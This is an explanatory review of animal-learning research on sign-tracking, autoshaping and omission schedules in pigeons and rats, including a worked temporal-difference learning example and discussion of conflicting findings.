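# Sign-tracking and incentive salience: how reward cues come to be wanted in themselves

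## What conditioning is and what a reward cue can do

Sign-tracking is behaviour in which an animal approaches and handles a cue that regularly precedes a reward, although handling the cue does nothing to bring the reward. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, mostly in pigeons and rats, to find out how a signal acquires motivational force. Incentive salience is one influential theory's name for this force, a pull that makes a cue attractive and sought after and is distinct from both the pleasure a reward gives and the information a cue carries.

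In the usual experiment, a rat sits in a small chamber with a food cup in one wall. A backlit lever slides out beside the cup for eight seconds. As it retracts, a banana-flavoured pellet drops into the cup, whether the rat has pressed the lever, sniffed it or ignored it. After a few days, one rat runs to the lever whenever it appears and nibbles and gnaws it until it retracts. Another rat with the same training glances at the lever, then waits with its nose in the food cup. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled six years of such tests on 1,878 rats, with 25 pairings of lever and pellet a day for five days. Large numbers of rats behaved in each of these ways, and many others alternated between lever and cup. The rats ate freely in their home cages, so hunger does not explain the gnawing.

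Both rats have learned that the lever signals food, since the one at the cup would be unlikely to wait there otherwise. But only the other rat treats the lever itself as if it were worth having.

### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

The lever procedure is an instance of Pavlovian learning, in which the reward follows the cue whatever the animal does. In Ivan Pavlov's own example, a metronome ticked shortly before a dog got food, and after several repetitions the dog salivated to the ticking. Textbooks call the cue a conditioned stimulus (CS) and the food an unconditioned stimulus (US), because food produces a response without training. The salivation, or the gnawing, is the conditioned response, and it depends on the cue and reward being paired. In Meyer and colleagues' data, 51 rats received levers and pellets at unrelated times, and these rats learned neither to approach the lever nor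 to go to the cup when the lever appeared.

In instrumental learning, also called operant learning, the reward depends on an action. Edward Thorndike shut young cats in boxes with various latches. A cat that worked the latch could get out and eat a piece of food. Over repeated trials, the successful movement became more likely.

That distinction sorts procedures cleanly, but it sorts what goes on inside the animal less well. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) explains why. Any instrumental procedure contains a situation, an action and an outcome, in that order, so the animal can also learn that the situation comes before the reward. The cat that must work a latch, for example, also sees the latch shortly before it eats. An experimenter can remove the instrumental part of a Pavlovian procedure by cancelling the reward whenever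 the animal responds, but Lewon and Domjan doubt that anyone could remove the Pavlovian part of an instrumental one. In almost any experiment where a rat presses a lever for food, then, some of the pressing may come from attraction to the lever rather than work for the food.

### Four things a cue may come to do

A cue that has repeatedly preceded food may predict the food, attract the animal, serve as a reward for a new action, and invigorate actions already under way. A cue may do some of these things without the others, and the most informative experiments on sign-tracking separate them.

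An animal shows that it can predict a reward by preparing for it. Over the five days of training, the rats that waited at the cup visited it far more often during the eight seconds when the lever was present and less often between lever presentations, so they had learned when to expect food. Meyer and colleagues call a cue "cold" if it only predicts the reward and "hot" if it also motivates the animal to act.

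Attraction is simpler to measure. The experimenters record how often the rat deflects the lever, on what share of trials it does so, and how quickly it gets there. Outside the laboratory, such measures would do little to separate attraction to the cue from attraction to the reward, because the two are usually in the same spot. A bird that pecks at a wormhole, for example, is approaching the sign and the worm at once. Putting the lever and the food cup in different places lets the experimenters see which one the rat approaches.

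To test whether the cue can reward a new action, experimenters change the chamber. In the version Meyer and colleagues describe, they remove the food cup, put the retractable lever in its place in the centre of the wall, and add a hole on either side for the rat's nose. Poking one hole extends the lever for two to four seconds. Poking the other does nothing, so those pokes measure how often the rat would poke anyway. The test lasts 40 minutes, and no food is given. If the rat pokes the working hole more than the idle one, it has learned a new action whose only result is the sight of the lever, and psychologists call the lever a conditioned reinforcer.

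The remaining power, invigoration, is called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Lewon and Domjan describe an early experiment of this type by William Estes. His rats first heard a tone paired with food in a chamber that had no lever. They then learned to press a lever for food, without the tone. In the final test, pressing the lever earned nothing, and the tone sounded from time to time. The rats pressed more during the tone, although they had never had the chance to learn that the tone and pressing went together. Experimenters leave food out of the test because new pellets could otherwise explain a change in pressing.

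*The three principles of action* (Cartoni, Puglisi-Allegra and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes two forms of transfer. Transfer is specific when the cue and the action have led to the same reward, and general when they have led to different ones. In work that Meyer and colleagues review, a shift from hunger to fullness changed general transfer but not specific transfer. General transfer therefore looks more like arousal, and specific transfer more like a reminder of one particular food. Current experiments can measure both in a single session. In *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons* (2025), rats had two levers, neither of which delivered anything. The experimenters waited eight minutes for pressing to decline, then played a noise or a clicker for two minutes at a time. They compared pressing on each lever during the sound with pressing in the two minutes before it.

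Approach and conditioned reinforcement are related but can occur separately. In two sets of rats that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation between a rat's tendency to approach the lever and its willingness to poke for it was 0.62 and 0.64, so each measure accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the other. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, trained 47 rats with the lever and then with a tone in its place. Every type of rat went to the food cup when the tone sounded, yet all types later poked a hole to hear three seconds of it, so a cue can evidently be worth working for even if the animal doesn't approach it. The rats that had gnawed the lever worked no harder for the tone than those that had waited at the cup. The loudspeaker's position near the ceiling probably doesn't explain why no rat went to it, because earlier work had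 found that rats seldom approach a food-paired sound even when they can tell where it comes from.

The tests can also interfere with one another. A lever that attracts the rat makes a poor cue for a transfer experiment because it draws the rat away from whatever it is supposed to press. Researchers therefore tend to test transfer with sounds and approach with levers or lights, so results about "the cue" in one kind of study do not carry over to the other as easily as readers might assume from the shared term.

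### How value moves from the reward to the cue

Repeatedly pairing a cue with food is not always enough for an animal to learn that the cue predicts food. Suppose a rat has already learned that a tone precedes food, and a light is then presented with the tone on every trial. When later tested with the light alone, the rat responds weakly, even though food followed the light as often as it would have for a rat that had never heard the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that animals learn from surprise, and the rat learned nothing about the light because the tone already led it to expect the food.

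Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that also trains robots and game-playing programs, has a formula for learning of this kind. Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* uses it to explain Pavlovian learning in animals:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the animal's current situation, such as "lever in view", and s′ is its next situation. V(s) is the current estimate of how much reward is still to come from s onward, and r is the reward received between s and s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the future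 reward now expected, minus what the animal had expected a moment earlier.

As an example, we can divide the eight seconds of the lever experiment into an early moment, when the lever has just appeared, and a late moment, when it is about to retract. A pellet counts as 1, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and both values start at 0. The wait between levers is long and irregular, so we hold its value at 0 throughout.

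| Trial | Error when the lever appears | Value of the early moment after the trial | Error when the pellet drops | Value of the late moment after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

On trial 1 the pellet is a complete surprise, and the late moment takes on half the pellet's value. On trial 2 no food arrives as the early moment gives way to the late one, but the late moment now has a value of 0.5 and the early one has a value of 0. The bracket comes to 0 + 0.5 − 0, so the early moment's value rises to 0.25. By trial 4 the lever's appearance produces a larger error than the pellet does. With further training both values approach 1, the pellet stops being a surprise, and all of the error occurs when the lever slides in. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of the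 brain chemical dopamine carry this error.

The formula adds r and γV(s′), so a rise in expected food produces learning just as food itself does. This is how a cue can train an animal to respond to another cue. In Pavlov's laboratory, a dog that already salivated to a metronome was shown a black square before the ticking, with no food afterwards. Within ten trials it salivated at the square. If γ is set to 0, the formula reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which accounts for blocking but cannot produce this second-order learning because it has no term for future value. Gershman points out that the value the square gains under the full formula is temporary, since food never follows it. After many such pairings, animals do come to treat the added cue as a sign that food is not coming.

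The formula doesn't predict what the animal will do. With a value of 0.9 for "lever in view", a rat could either gnaw the lever or wait at the cup, so explaining the difference between the two rats also requires an account of how values turn into movements.

This rule also describes only one kind of learning, called model-free, in which the animal stores a value for each situation and corrects it by trial and error, without recording why the value is high. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out the value when it needs it. The difference appears when the reward changes while the animal cannot act to get it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by following them with a nauseating injection while the lever was out of reach. When the lever came back, the rats pressed it less from the start, before pressing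 could have taught them anything new. A purely stored value could not have dropped so soon. But in a later experiment by Adams, rats that had earned 500 pellets instead of 100 went on pressing much as before, so rats seem capable of both kinds of learning. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, review proposals that lever-gnawing rats rely more on model-free learning and rats that wait at the cup rely more on model-based learning.

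### A sign of food, or a thing to be had

The gnawing rat may want the lever only as a sign of food, or it may have come to pursue the lever itself. Neither watching it gnaw nor the nose-poke test alone can show which is true. A rat that pokes for 40 minutes to see the lever may still be looking for a pellet, because the lever has signaled food on every earlier occasion.

A better test separates the lever's appeal from the food's. The experimenter can make the pellets unappealing, as Adams and Dickinson did, and see whether the rat also loses interest in the lever. Or the experimenter can cancel the pellet on any trial in which the rat touches the lever. A rat that cares about the lever only for the sake of food should then stop touching it. Brief persistence would prove little, because a model-free learner needs time to correct an outdated value. The evidence would be stronger if a rat that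 still wanted the pellets kept going to the lever after hundreds of trials in which it could learn that touching the lever cancels the pellet.

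## How pairing alone makes animals approach and peck a cue

The work on rats and levers grew out of an experiment on pigeons. In the 1960s, experimenters usually trained pigeons by hand to peck a key (a small translucent disc on the chamber wall, with a lamp and a switch behind it). They shaped the behaviour by giving a bird grain for turning towards the key, then only for stepping towards it, and finally only for pecking it. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins wanted to know whether a pigeon would learn to peck without this training.

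*Auto-shaping of the Pigeon's Key-Peck* (1968) reports an experiment in which a key lit up for a few seconds and a hopper of grain then rose below it. The pigeons did not have to do anything to get the grain. Each had two sessions of 80 trials. According to Lewon and Domjan, 68 of 70 birds pecked the lit key at some point, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. The birds first became excited while the light was on, then moved towards the key, and finally pecked it.

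Birds that got the grain before the light did not reliably start to peck. In his thesis on the same method, *Some Effects of Unconditional Reinforcement in the Pigeon*, Brown concluded that pecking depended on the light being followed by food. He also found that before his pigeons began to peck, they began to do things that brought the light into view. They preferred to look at a light that signaled food over a similar light that carried no information.

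In the original procedure, a peck turned off the light and brought the grain at once, so reward for pecking could explain every peck after the first. Brown and Jenkins also trained 12 birds whose pecks had no such effect, and 7 of them pecked very little or not at all. It was therefore possible that pairing starts the pecking and reward keeps it going. Later work made this unlikely. In *Pavlovian Appetitive Contingencies and Approach Versus Withdrawal to Conditioned Stimuli in Pigeons*, Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst (1974) trained three birds whose pecks had no effect. By the fourth session each bird was pecking on more than 87 per cent of trials, and pecking generally stayed at that level for the rest of the 21 days.

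### Why the result was a surprise

Psychologists had come to believe that signals evoked the responses of glands and internal muscles, such as salivation, while rewards and punishments built up movements of the limbs, head and trunk. Wessells (1974), in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, points out that the apparatus had helped to preserve this division. Pavlovian experimenters often restrained their animals, which therefore could not walk up to a signal. Researchers on instrumental learning had chosen the pigeon chamber because it seemed to contain nothing that would evoke a peck. They used the peck as their standard example of an act that animals learn through its consequences, but pigeons had now begun to peck without such consequences.

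The natural reply was that the grain had reinforced the birds' behavior by accident. B. F. Skinner had made this argument in 1948 about what he called superstition in pigeons. As Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe his experiment, hungry birds got five seconds of grain every 15 seconds whatever they did, and nearly every bird developed its own ritual. Skinner's explanation was that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the grain arrives, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time grain arrives. By the same process, a pigeon that happened to glance at the lit key just before the grain arrived might end up pecking it.

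Wasserman (1973), in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck*, recorded when his birds pecked during each eight-second light. Four of the six pecked most just after the light came on and slowed down as the grain became due. If accidental reward were causing the pecks, they should instead bunch towards the end of the light, because a reward most strengthens whatever comes immediately before it. The pattern is also awkward for a simple Pavlovian account, since a dog that hears a long signal salivates mostly towards its end.

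Another test of whether chance reward explains pecking uses birds that already peck. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, a later review of free-food experiments, covers studies in which pigeons first earned grain by pecking and then got it free at similar intervals. The birds were still pecking when the switch came, so grain must often have followed a peck by chance. Yet in many of these experiments pecking declined, often almost to nothing. Chance reward may still explain some details, such as the pecks in Wasserman's experiment that drifted onto the wall around the key or stopped just short of it. He thought it a plausible reason for them, since grain followed a near miss as surely as a hit. But chance reward explains much less well why birds peck the key in the first place, and even less well why they keep pecking when each peck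 cancels the grain.

### Prediction matters, not the number of pairings

Light and grain can occur together many times without any bird learning to peck reliably. Elkan Gamzu and David Williams showed this in the early 1970s with a procedure that Wessells describes in detail. Every second of the session carried a 3 per cent chance of grain, or about one delivery every 33 seconds. The key lit up at irregular intervals for up to 8.6 seconds, so about one light in four coincided with food. But food was just as likely when the key was dark, and the birds did not learn to peck. In their other arrangement, Gamzu and Williams withheld grain during the dark periods and left the lit periods unchanged. The light coincided with food exactly as often as before, but birds that started with this arrangement came to peck the key at high rates.

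The experimenters then switched these pecking birds to the arrangement in which grain came at any time, and the pecking soon faded. This is further evidence against accidental reward, because the birds were pecking often at the time of the switch and grain still followed some of their pecks.

The second experiment by Wasserman and colleagues supports the same point with more food. Birds given grain at random received about 60 helpings a session, compared with an average of 18 for birds that could get grain only during the light or in the 30 seconds after it. Yet the birds fed at random neither pecked the key nor consistently approached it. Learning from prediction error explains this much as it explains blocking. A bird that gets grain at random comes to expect it from the chamber as a whole, so the light predicts no additional food.

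Wessells tried a version with two identical lights. They came on together on every rewarded trial, so both preceded food equally often. But three-quarters of the time that the right-hand light came on, it was alone and no food followed. When both lights were on, all four birds pecked the left one. After Wessells swapped the lights' roles, three of the four came to peck the right-hand one, though at low rates.

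Pigeons keep away from a signal that predicts food is not coming. Counting pecks cannot reveal this, because a bird that avoids the key and a bird that ignores it both score zero. Wasserman and colleagues therefore built a chamber with a key on each side and a floor that tilted like a seesaw, and measured the share of time the bird stood on the side of the lit key. A bird indifferent to the light would score about 50 per cent.

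| Relation between light and grain | Average share of light time spent on the lit side |
|---|---|
| Grain directly after the light | 86% |
| Light without any grain in the session | 49% |
| Grain directly before the light | 47% |
| Grain only in the dark periods, well away from the light | 32% |

These groups are small (two to eight birds), but seven pigeons experienced both the top and bottom arrangements, and all seven approached the light in one and withdrew from it in the other.

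What a bird has already learned about a light affects how it later responds to it. Two pigeons that had first learned that the light meant no grain needed 15 and 17 sessions of ordinary pairing before they pecked on three-quarters of a day's trials, and a third was generally still pecking only once a session after three weeks. Birds that had merely seen the light without food needed no more than three days. Gamzu and Williams had found that pecking was similarly impaired for 35 sessions in birds that started with random grain. When Wessells repeated the experiment with four pigeons, three acquired fixed habits other than pecking during the random phase, and variants of these habits then came under the control of the light. These birds were responding to the light rather than disregarding it, which a count of pecks alone would have missed. Wessells also tested whether the old habits were holding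 pecking back, but the results were mixed.

### Cues an animal can go to

The best cues for autoshaping are small, visible and in one place. Wasserman discovered by accident how much this matters when he trained six pigeons in a completely dark chamber, expecting the lit key to stand out more. Only one pecked the key in seven days. The others had clearly noticed the light, because they startled when it came on even with their backs to it. One walked to a corner and bobbed its head, another held its head in the hopper opening, and a third swayed and cooed in front of the hopper.

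He then switched on a lamp that lit the chamber continuously. Within two sessions, all five birds that had never pecked the key had done so, one of them on the 11th trial. When he turned the lamp off again, pecking fell in every bird. He explains that in the dark the key lit up the entire chamber, so the corner and the hopper brightened just before the grain as reliably as the key did, and different birds directed their behaviour at different ones. With the lamp on, only the key changed. The same idea suggests a new explanation for Skinner's superstitious pigeons. They had no signal except the passage of time, so each may have directed its behaviour at some feature of the chamber that it happened to be facing.

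Rats seldom approach the source of a sound, as the tone experiment by Meyer, Cogan and Robinson showed. A study that uses only a tone can therefore easily miss the attraction that a lever would have revealed.

Many kinds of animals approach or handle a suitable cue. In 1974 Wessells listed squirrel monkeys, dogs, rats, bobwhite quail, chickens and fish in addition to pigeons. *Hand rearing affects emotional responses but not basic cognitive performance* reports the same behavior in starlings. A key lit up for 40 seconds before each delivery of food pellets, 33 times a day. Ten of the 32 birds had not pecked the key after two days. Nine of these started once a partition confined them near it, and the last started only when someone taped a mealworm to it.

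### Does the cue stand in for the reward?

A pigeon eats grain with sharp pecks and an open beak. It drinks by putting a nearly closed beak into the water and pumping. Jenkins and Moore (1973), in *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, filmed pigeons at the key and measured how hard they struck it. When the light preceded grain, hungry birds pecked the key the way they peck grain. When it preceded water, thirsty birds touched the key more slowly and gently while making licking and swallowing movements.

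Jenkins and Moore also tested whether hunger and thirst caused this difference directly, without any learning about the lights. They deprived some birds of both food and water and gave them two lights in the same session, one followed by grain and the other by water. Observers who judged the form of the responses found that the birds tended to "eat" the food light and "drink" the water light. Since the birds were equally hungry and thirsty in front of both lights, the difference must have come from what each light had been paired with.

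These results are the best evidence for stimulus substitution, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. The idea is that a cue that precedes a reward comes to evoke the same response as the reward, so the pigeon treats the light as if it were grain. This account is appealingly simple, and it predicts both that the bird will respond and what form the response will take.

Detailed measurements show that pigeons' key pecks only partly resemble real eating and drinking. Lamon and Zeigler (1988), in *Control of pecking response form in the pigeon*, compared them on force, duration, eye closure and gape, which is how far the beak opens. Only gape reliably differed between food and water in both the real and the conditioned responses. The force of the birds' key pecks did not match the force they used on the reward. Rewarding particular gapes can also change how far the beak opens. Deich, Allan and Zeigler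 (1988), in *Conjunctive differentiation of gape during food-reinforced keypecking in the pigeon*, fed three pigeons only for key pecks with an unusually wide or an unusually narrow gape, and all three shifted their gape in the rewarded direction. However, gapes under 4 millimetres remained rare even when narrow gapes were rewarded with food pellets, which were 4.9 millimetres across.

A more serious difficulty is that animals often do things to a cue that they never do to the reward. Brown and Jenkins had already noticed that their birds explored and moved about before they pecked, which is not how pigeons treat grain. In 1976 Guy Woodruff and David Williams delivered water straight into pigeons' mouths. The water made the birds mumble and swallow, and they had no need to move to get it, yet they approached and touched the light that preceded it. In another 1973 experiment, Wasserman put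 young chicks in a cold chamber and lit a key shortly before a heat lamp came on. The chicks pecked the key and snuggled up to it, although under the lamp they spread their wings and stood still.

The animal's response also depends on what the cue is. William Timberlake and Douglas Grant (1975) used a live rat as the signal, wheeling it into the chamber just before a food pellet arrived. The subjects sniffed it and made the sort of contact that rats make with one another, whereas they should have tried to bite it if it stood in for food. Peter Holland (1977) paired the same food with a light for some rats and a tone for others. The light made rats rear up on their hind legs, and the tone made them jerk their heads.

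Woodruff and Williams proposed that a cue brings out ready-made patterns of behavior that a species uses to *seek* a reward, which may differ from those it uses to consume one. This fits the chicks well, since a chick gets warmth from a hen by pushing and pecking at her feathers. It also fits the rats, which are social feeders and might well follow a companion to food, and Jenkins and Moore's pigeons, since pigeons seek grain and eat it with nearly the same movements. The proposal's weakness is that its predictions are less definite, because one must already know a good deal about how a species finds its food, water or warmth to predict what an animal will do to a new cue. Stimulus substitution fails as a general rule, but the nature of the reward clearly affects what the animal does to the cue.

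### When going to the sign gets in the way

Some of the most vivid cases come from Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and commercial displays and had no interest in Pavlovian learning. They described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). In one case, they taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin but was reluctant to let go, and rubbed it against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the task required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as raccoons handle food in water.

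Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". They did it briskly at first, but over some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts, toss them in the air and root at them again. Eventually, one pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, a shift from the trained act towards the animal's natural ways of getting food.

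Their name describes the result but doesn't explain why the coins in particular attract the behaviour. Autoshaping suggests a reason, because the trainers' task, like any instrumental task, also contained a Pavlovian relation: a coin came before every meal. On this reading, the pig roots at the coin because the coin has become a sign of food. The Brelands did not run the comparison that would settle this, in which coins appeared independently of food.

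Robert Boakes (1977) signalled food to rats with a lit lever and found that they often went to the food tray while the signal was on. He named this response goal-tracking. It is a sensible response, since it puts the rat in the right place when the food drops.

Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins introduced the term "sign-tracking" in *Sign-Tracking* (1974), using it for movement both towards signals of food and away from signals of no food. Their monograph describes a box about six feet long, with a grain hopper in the middle and a key light at one end. The grain was available for only a few seconds. When the light came on, pigeons ran to the end of the box and pecked at it, then hurried back to the hopper, often too late to get all of the grain. They kept doing this even though they could have eaten their fill by staying at the hopper. Because they usually got back in time to eat something,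 the light was still paired with food, which maintained the habit.

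## Whether the response survives when the cue stops paying

In the long box, a pigeon that went to the light missed only part of its meal, but under an omission schedule, an animal that touches the cue loses all the food due on that trial.

If the animal keeps touching the cue, food earned by touching can't be the reason, because there is none. But this doesn't show that the animal wants the cue for its own sake, because food still arrives whenever the animal doesn't touch the cue, so the cue still signals food. In extinction, the cue keeps appearing but food never follows, so any attraction that depends on the pairing should fade. Devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used on their lever-pressing rats, instead makes the food unappealing before the cue is presented again.

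### When a peck cancels the grain

Sheffield (1965) devised the omission schedule for dogs, cancelling their food whenever they salivated to the signal. The dogs began salivating to it anyway, and one, Vicki, kept doing so over 800 trials. But few psychologists thought that dogs salivate in order to get things, so pecking was a harder case. Williams and Williams studied it in *Auto-maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969).

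In an experiment that Lewon and Domjan report, a key lit up for six seconds before each delivery of grain, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Ten birds were trained under this omission rule from the first pairing, so pecking the lit key had never brought them food. All ten began to peck, and nine kept pecking, though at widely varying rates. Other birds had first received grain for pecking. After the switch to omission, they pecked only slightly less and continued for over 1,000 trials.

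Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, describe the controls. Williams and Williams found that pecking developed only if the light preceded grain at least some of the time, so the pigeons weren't pecking simply because they liked lit discs. The experimenters then lit two keys at the same moments, one that cancelled the grain when pecked and one that had no effect. The birds mostly pecked the key that had no effect, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched keys. In a further experiment, one key stayed lit throughout the session and only changed position after each trial. The birds pecked it when it was the only key available but neglected it when another key lit up just before the grain.

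A pigeon that moves its pecks to a neighbouring key to avoid losing grain must be sensitive in some way to the effects of its pecks. It is unclear why this sensitivity isn't enough to stop it pecking when there is only one key.

Measuring the sensitivity takes some care because, under omission, each peck also removes one pairing of light and grain. A bird that pecks on half its trials sees food follow the light only half the time, and it might peck less because the light has become a poorer signal. In 1972, Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, separated this effect from that of losing the grain by testing each bird with two keys. Pecks at a red key cancelled the grain. Pecks at a white key had no effect, but the experimenters gave grain after the white light only as often as the bird had obtained it after the red one. All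 eight pigeons pecked substantially more at the white key and preferred it when both keys lit up together. When the colours exchanged roles, the birds' behaviour shifted too. The two lights were equally good signals, so the birds were responding to the consequences of pecking. Losing the grain reduced their pecking but did not end it.

The pecks that remain under omission may be mostly short ones. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) timed individual pecks and found that nearly all pecks under omission lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When birds had to peck for their grain, their pecks were generally two to five times longer. Selectively rewarding long pecks changed how often they occurred, but selectively rewarding short pecks did not change how often those occurred. A bird's earliest pecks were short under every procedure. Schwartz and Williams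 proposed that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food directly increases them, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. This would fit the experiment with the red and white keys if omission removes long pecks and leaves short ones, but that experiment compared how much the birds pecked at each key, not how long their pecks lasted.

### Is the bird rewarded by the light going out?

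Williams and Williams's procedure may still have rewarded pecking indirectly. On trials without a peck, the key light went out just as the grain arrived, so darkness on the key might have become a conditioned reinforcer, and each peck produced it at once. This also explains why the birds' pecking came and went. Pecking would weaken the reinforcer, because the darkness then came without food, and a run of trials without pecks would restore it.

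In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, Schwartz tested the idea by keeping the key lit until the grain was withdrawn, so that darkness coincided with the end of the meal. For two of his four pigeons, a peck still turned off the light, and these birds pecked on 50 and 47 per cent of trials. For the other two, a peck cancelled the grain but did not affect the light, which stayed on for its full six seconds. They pecked on 66 and 65 per cent of trials. All four figures were higher than those of 10 of the 13 birds in the original study. The results show that pigeons will keep pecking even when a peck doesn't turn off the light. Two birds per arrangement are too few to show that leaving the light on increases pecking, and Schwartz attributed the difference to ordinary variation between birds.

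A related experiment shows how closely pecking follows what the light signals. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), a lit key preceded either food or an electric shock, and a peck prevented whichever was coming. When different colours signalled the two, the pigeons pecked on food trials, losing the food, and did not peck on shock trials, so they received the shock. A bird that pecked for the results would have done the opposite.

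### Pigeons that stopped pecking

*Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, 2006) reported that an omission schedule nearly eliminated pecking, a very different result from the original report more than thirty years earlier. Twelve pigeons spent 17 to 27 sessions on the schedule. Some had previously had about 15 sessions of ordinary pairing, some had had 168 to 237, and others had first learned to peck for food. Pecking nearly stopped in all these conditions, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, so even the longest earlier pairing had not made the response insensitive to its consequences. The experimenters also fitted a curve to the decline and estimated that pecking would level off close to the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training.

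In the original study, the first peck ended the trial, but Sanabria and colleagues left the light on for a fixed time, so a bird could peck repeatedly. Their peck rates therefore can't be converted directly to the earlier percentages. This difference hardly explains the disagreement, though, since the two birds that Schwartz tested with a light of fixed duration pecked on about two-thirds of trials.

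Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves differed. Only one pigeon in the original study stopped pecking. It collected over 90 per cent of its grain and behaved much like Sanabria's birds. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with a simulation in which attraction to the cue influences some animals more than others. They chose the simulation's settings by hand to match the known results, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. It would also require nearly all the birds in one laboratory to be sign-trackers and nearly all those in the other to be goal-trackers. Such a split is conceivable because the proportions differ between rat colonies, but nobody had classified either set of pigeons beforehand.

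In his master's thesis, *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, Wessells (1974) penalised a different movement, cancelling the grain if a bird even approached the key. He watched two pigeons through a window and worked the light with a hand switch. Both birds had been pecking on at least 90 per cent of trials. Under the new rule, their approaches fell to zero, although the light was by then followed by grain more often than before. When the key lit up, each bird still glanced at it, then walked to the other side of the front wall and paced there with its head held high, pausing to look at the key again.

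Wessells then watched several pigeons under the usual rule, in which only pecks cancelled the grain. They approached the key on nearly every trial but did not always peck it, so food often followed approach. He proposed a cycle in which food strengthens approach, and a bird that has approached the key is likely to peck it. Because pecking cancels the grain, it then declines until the bird again gets food for merely approaching. On this account, pigeons peck under omission partly because food often follows approach, the step that leads to pecking.

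Wessells's evidence for the link between approach and pecking is weaker than his evidence that a penalty can eliminate approach. Three birds first learned that grain followed a green light and not a white one, while a transparent barrier kept them from reaching the key. After the barrier was removed, they walked towards a key that showed a white line and then changed to green or white as they approached. They pecked green the first time it appeared and turned away from white, though they had never pecked either colour before. Wessells attributes this to the food that had followed their approaches to green. But green had also been the better sign of food, so Pavlovian conditioning could also explain the behaviour.

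### What the switch does not count

A key or lever records a contact only if the contact is forceful enough to close a switch. Townsend and Smith, in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics during omission* (2025), filmed rats to capture the contacts that don't close the switch. Forty rats had 12 sessions in which a lever came out for 10 seconds before a food pellet. A second lever, on the other side, came out just as often, but no pellet followed. Twenty rats then had five sessions of omission, and the other twenty had five of extinction. Under omission, only a press with at least 25 grams of force cancelled the pellet, so a rat could sniff the lever or rest a paw on it and still be fed.

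The switch recorded almost the same number of lever deflections in the two groups. The counts fell steeply in both but did not reach zero in either. A scorer who did not know which group each rat was in used video to classify its behaviour in each second of ten trials per session. Most rats on the omission schedule still spent at least 80 per cent of the scored time on behaviour directed at the lever. They bit and grabbed it less, but sniffed it, stared at it and touched it lightly more. By their last session, the rats in extinction spent nearly all the time the lever was out grooming, looking elsewhere or otherwise ignoring it.

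In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation*, Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) had already seen the same change to gentler contact over seven days of omission. The change helped the rats collect more pellets as the days went by.

In the dispute about pigeons, a key-peck count near zero, like the one Sanabria and colleagues obtained, could come from birds that had lost interest in the light or from birds that stood in front of it without pecking. Wessells's observations make the second explanation plausible, since his birds approached on virtually every trial under the usual omission rule. Only film of pigeons that have stopped pecking could show which is correct. If the birds still approach the light, both sides could be partly right, because omission can nearly eliminate the pecks that cancel food, as Sanabria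 and colleagues found, and still leave much of the attraction that interested Williams and Williams.

The rats also look more sensible in the films than accounts of omission often suggest. A rat that sniffs the lever loses no pellets, and a pellet even follows the sniffing, just as grain followed approach in Wessells's cycle, so reward may help to maintain gentle contact. A rat does lose a pellet when it deflects the lever, but some deflections also remained in extinction, when they had no effect on food. Townsend and Smith's results are therefore good evidence that a cue still attracts an animal under omission, but rather weak evidence that the animal will give up food to touch it. The evidence that animals will do so comes mainly from the pigeon experiments of the 1960s and 1970s.

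Across these experiments, animals tend to stop making the movement that loses them food but keep making the most similar one that doesn't. Pigeons that lose grain by pecking one key peck the key beside it, and those that lose grain by approaching look from a distance instead. Rats sniff rather than press when pressing loses them pellets.

### When the food stops coming

After 125 presentations of the lever without a pellet, most of the rats in extinction left it alone. So the attraction lasts only if food follows the lever at least occasionally. Under omission, the rats still got occasional pellets because they held back on some trials.

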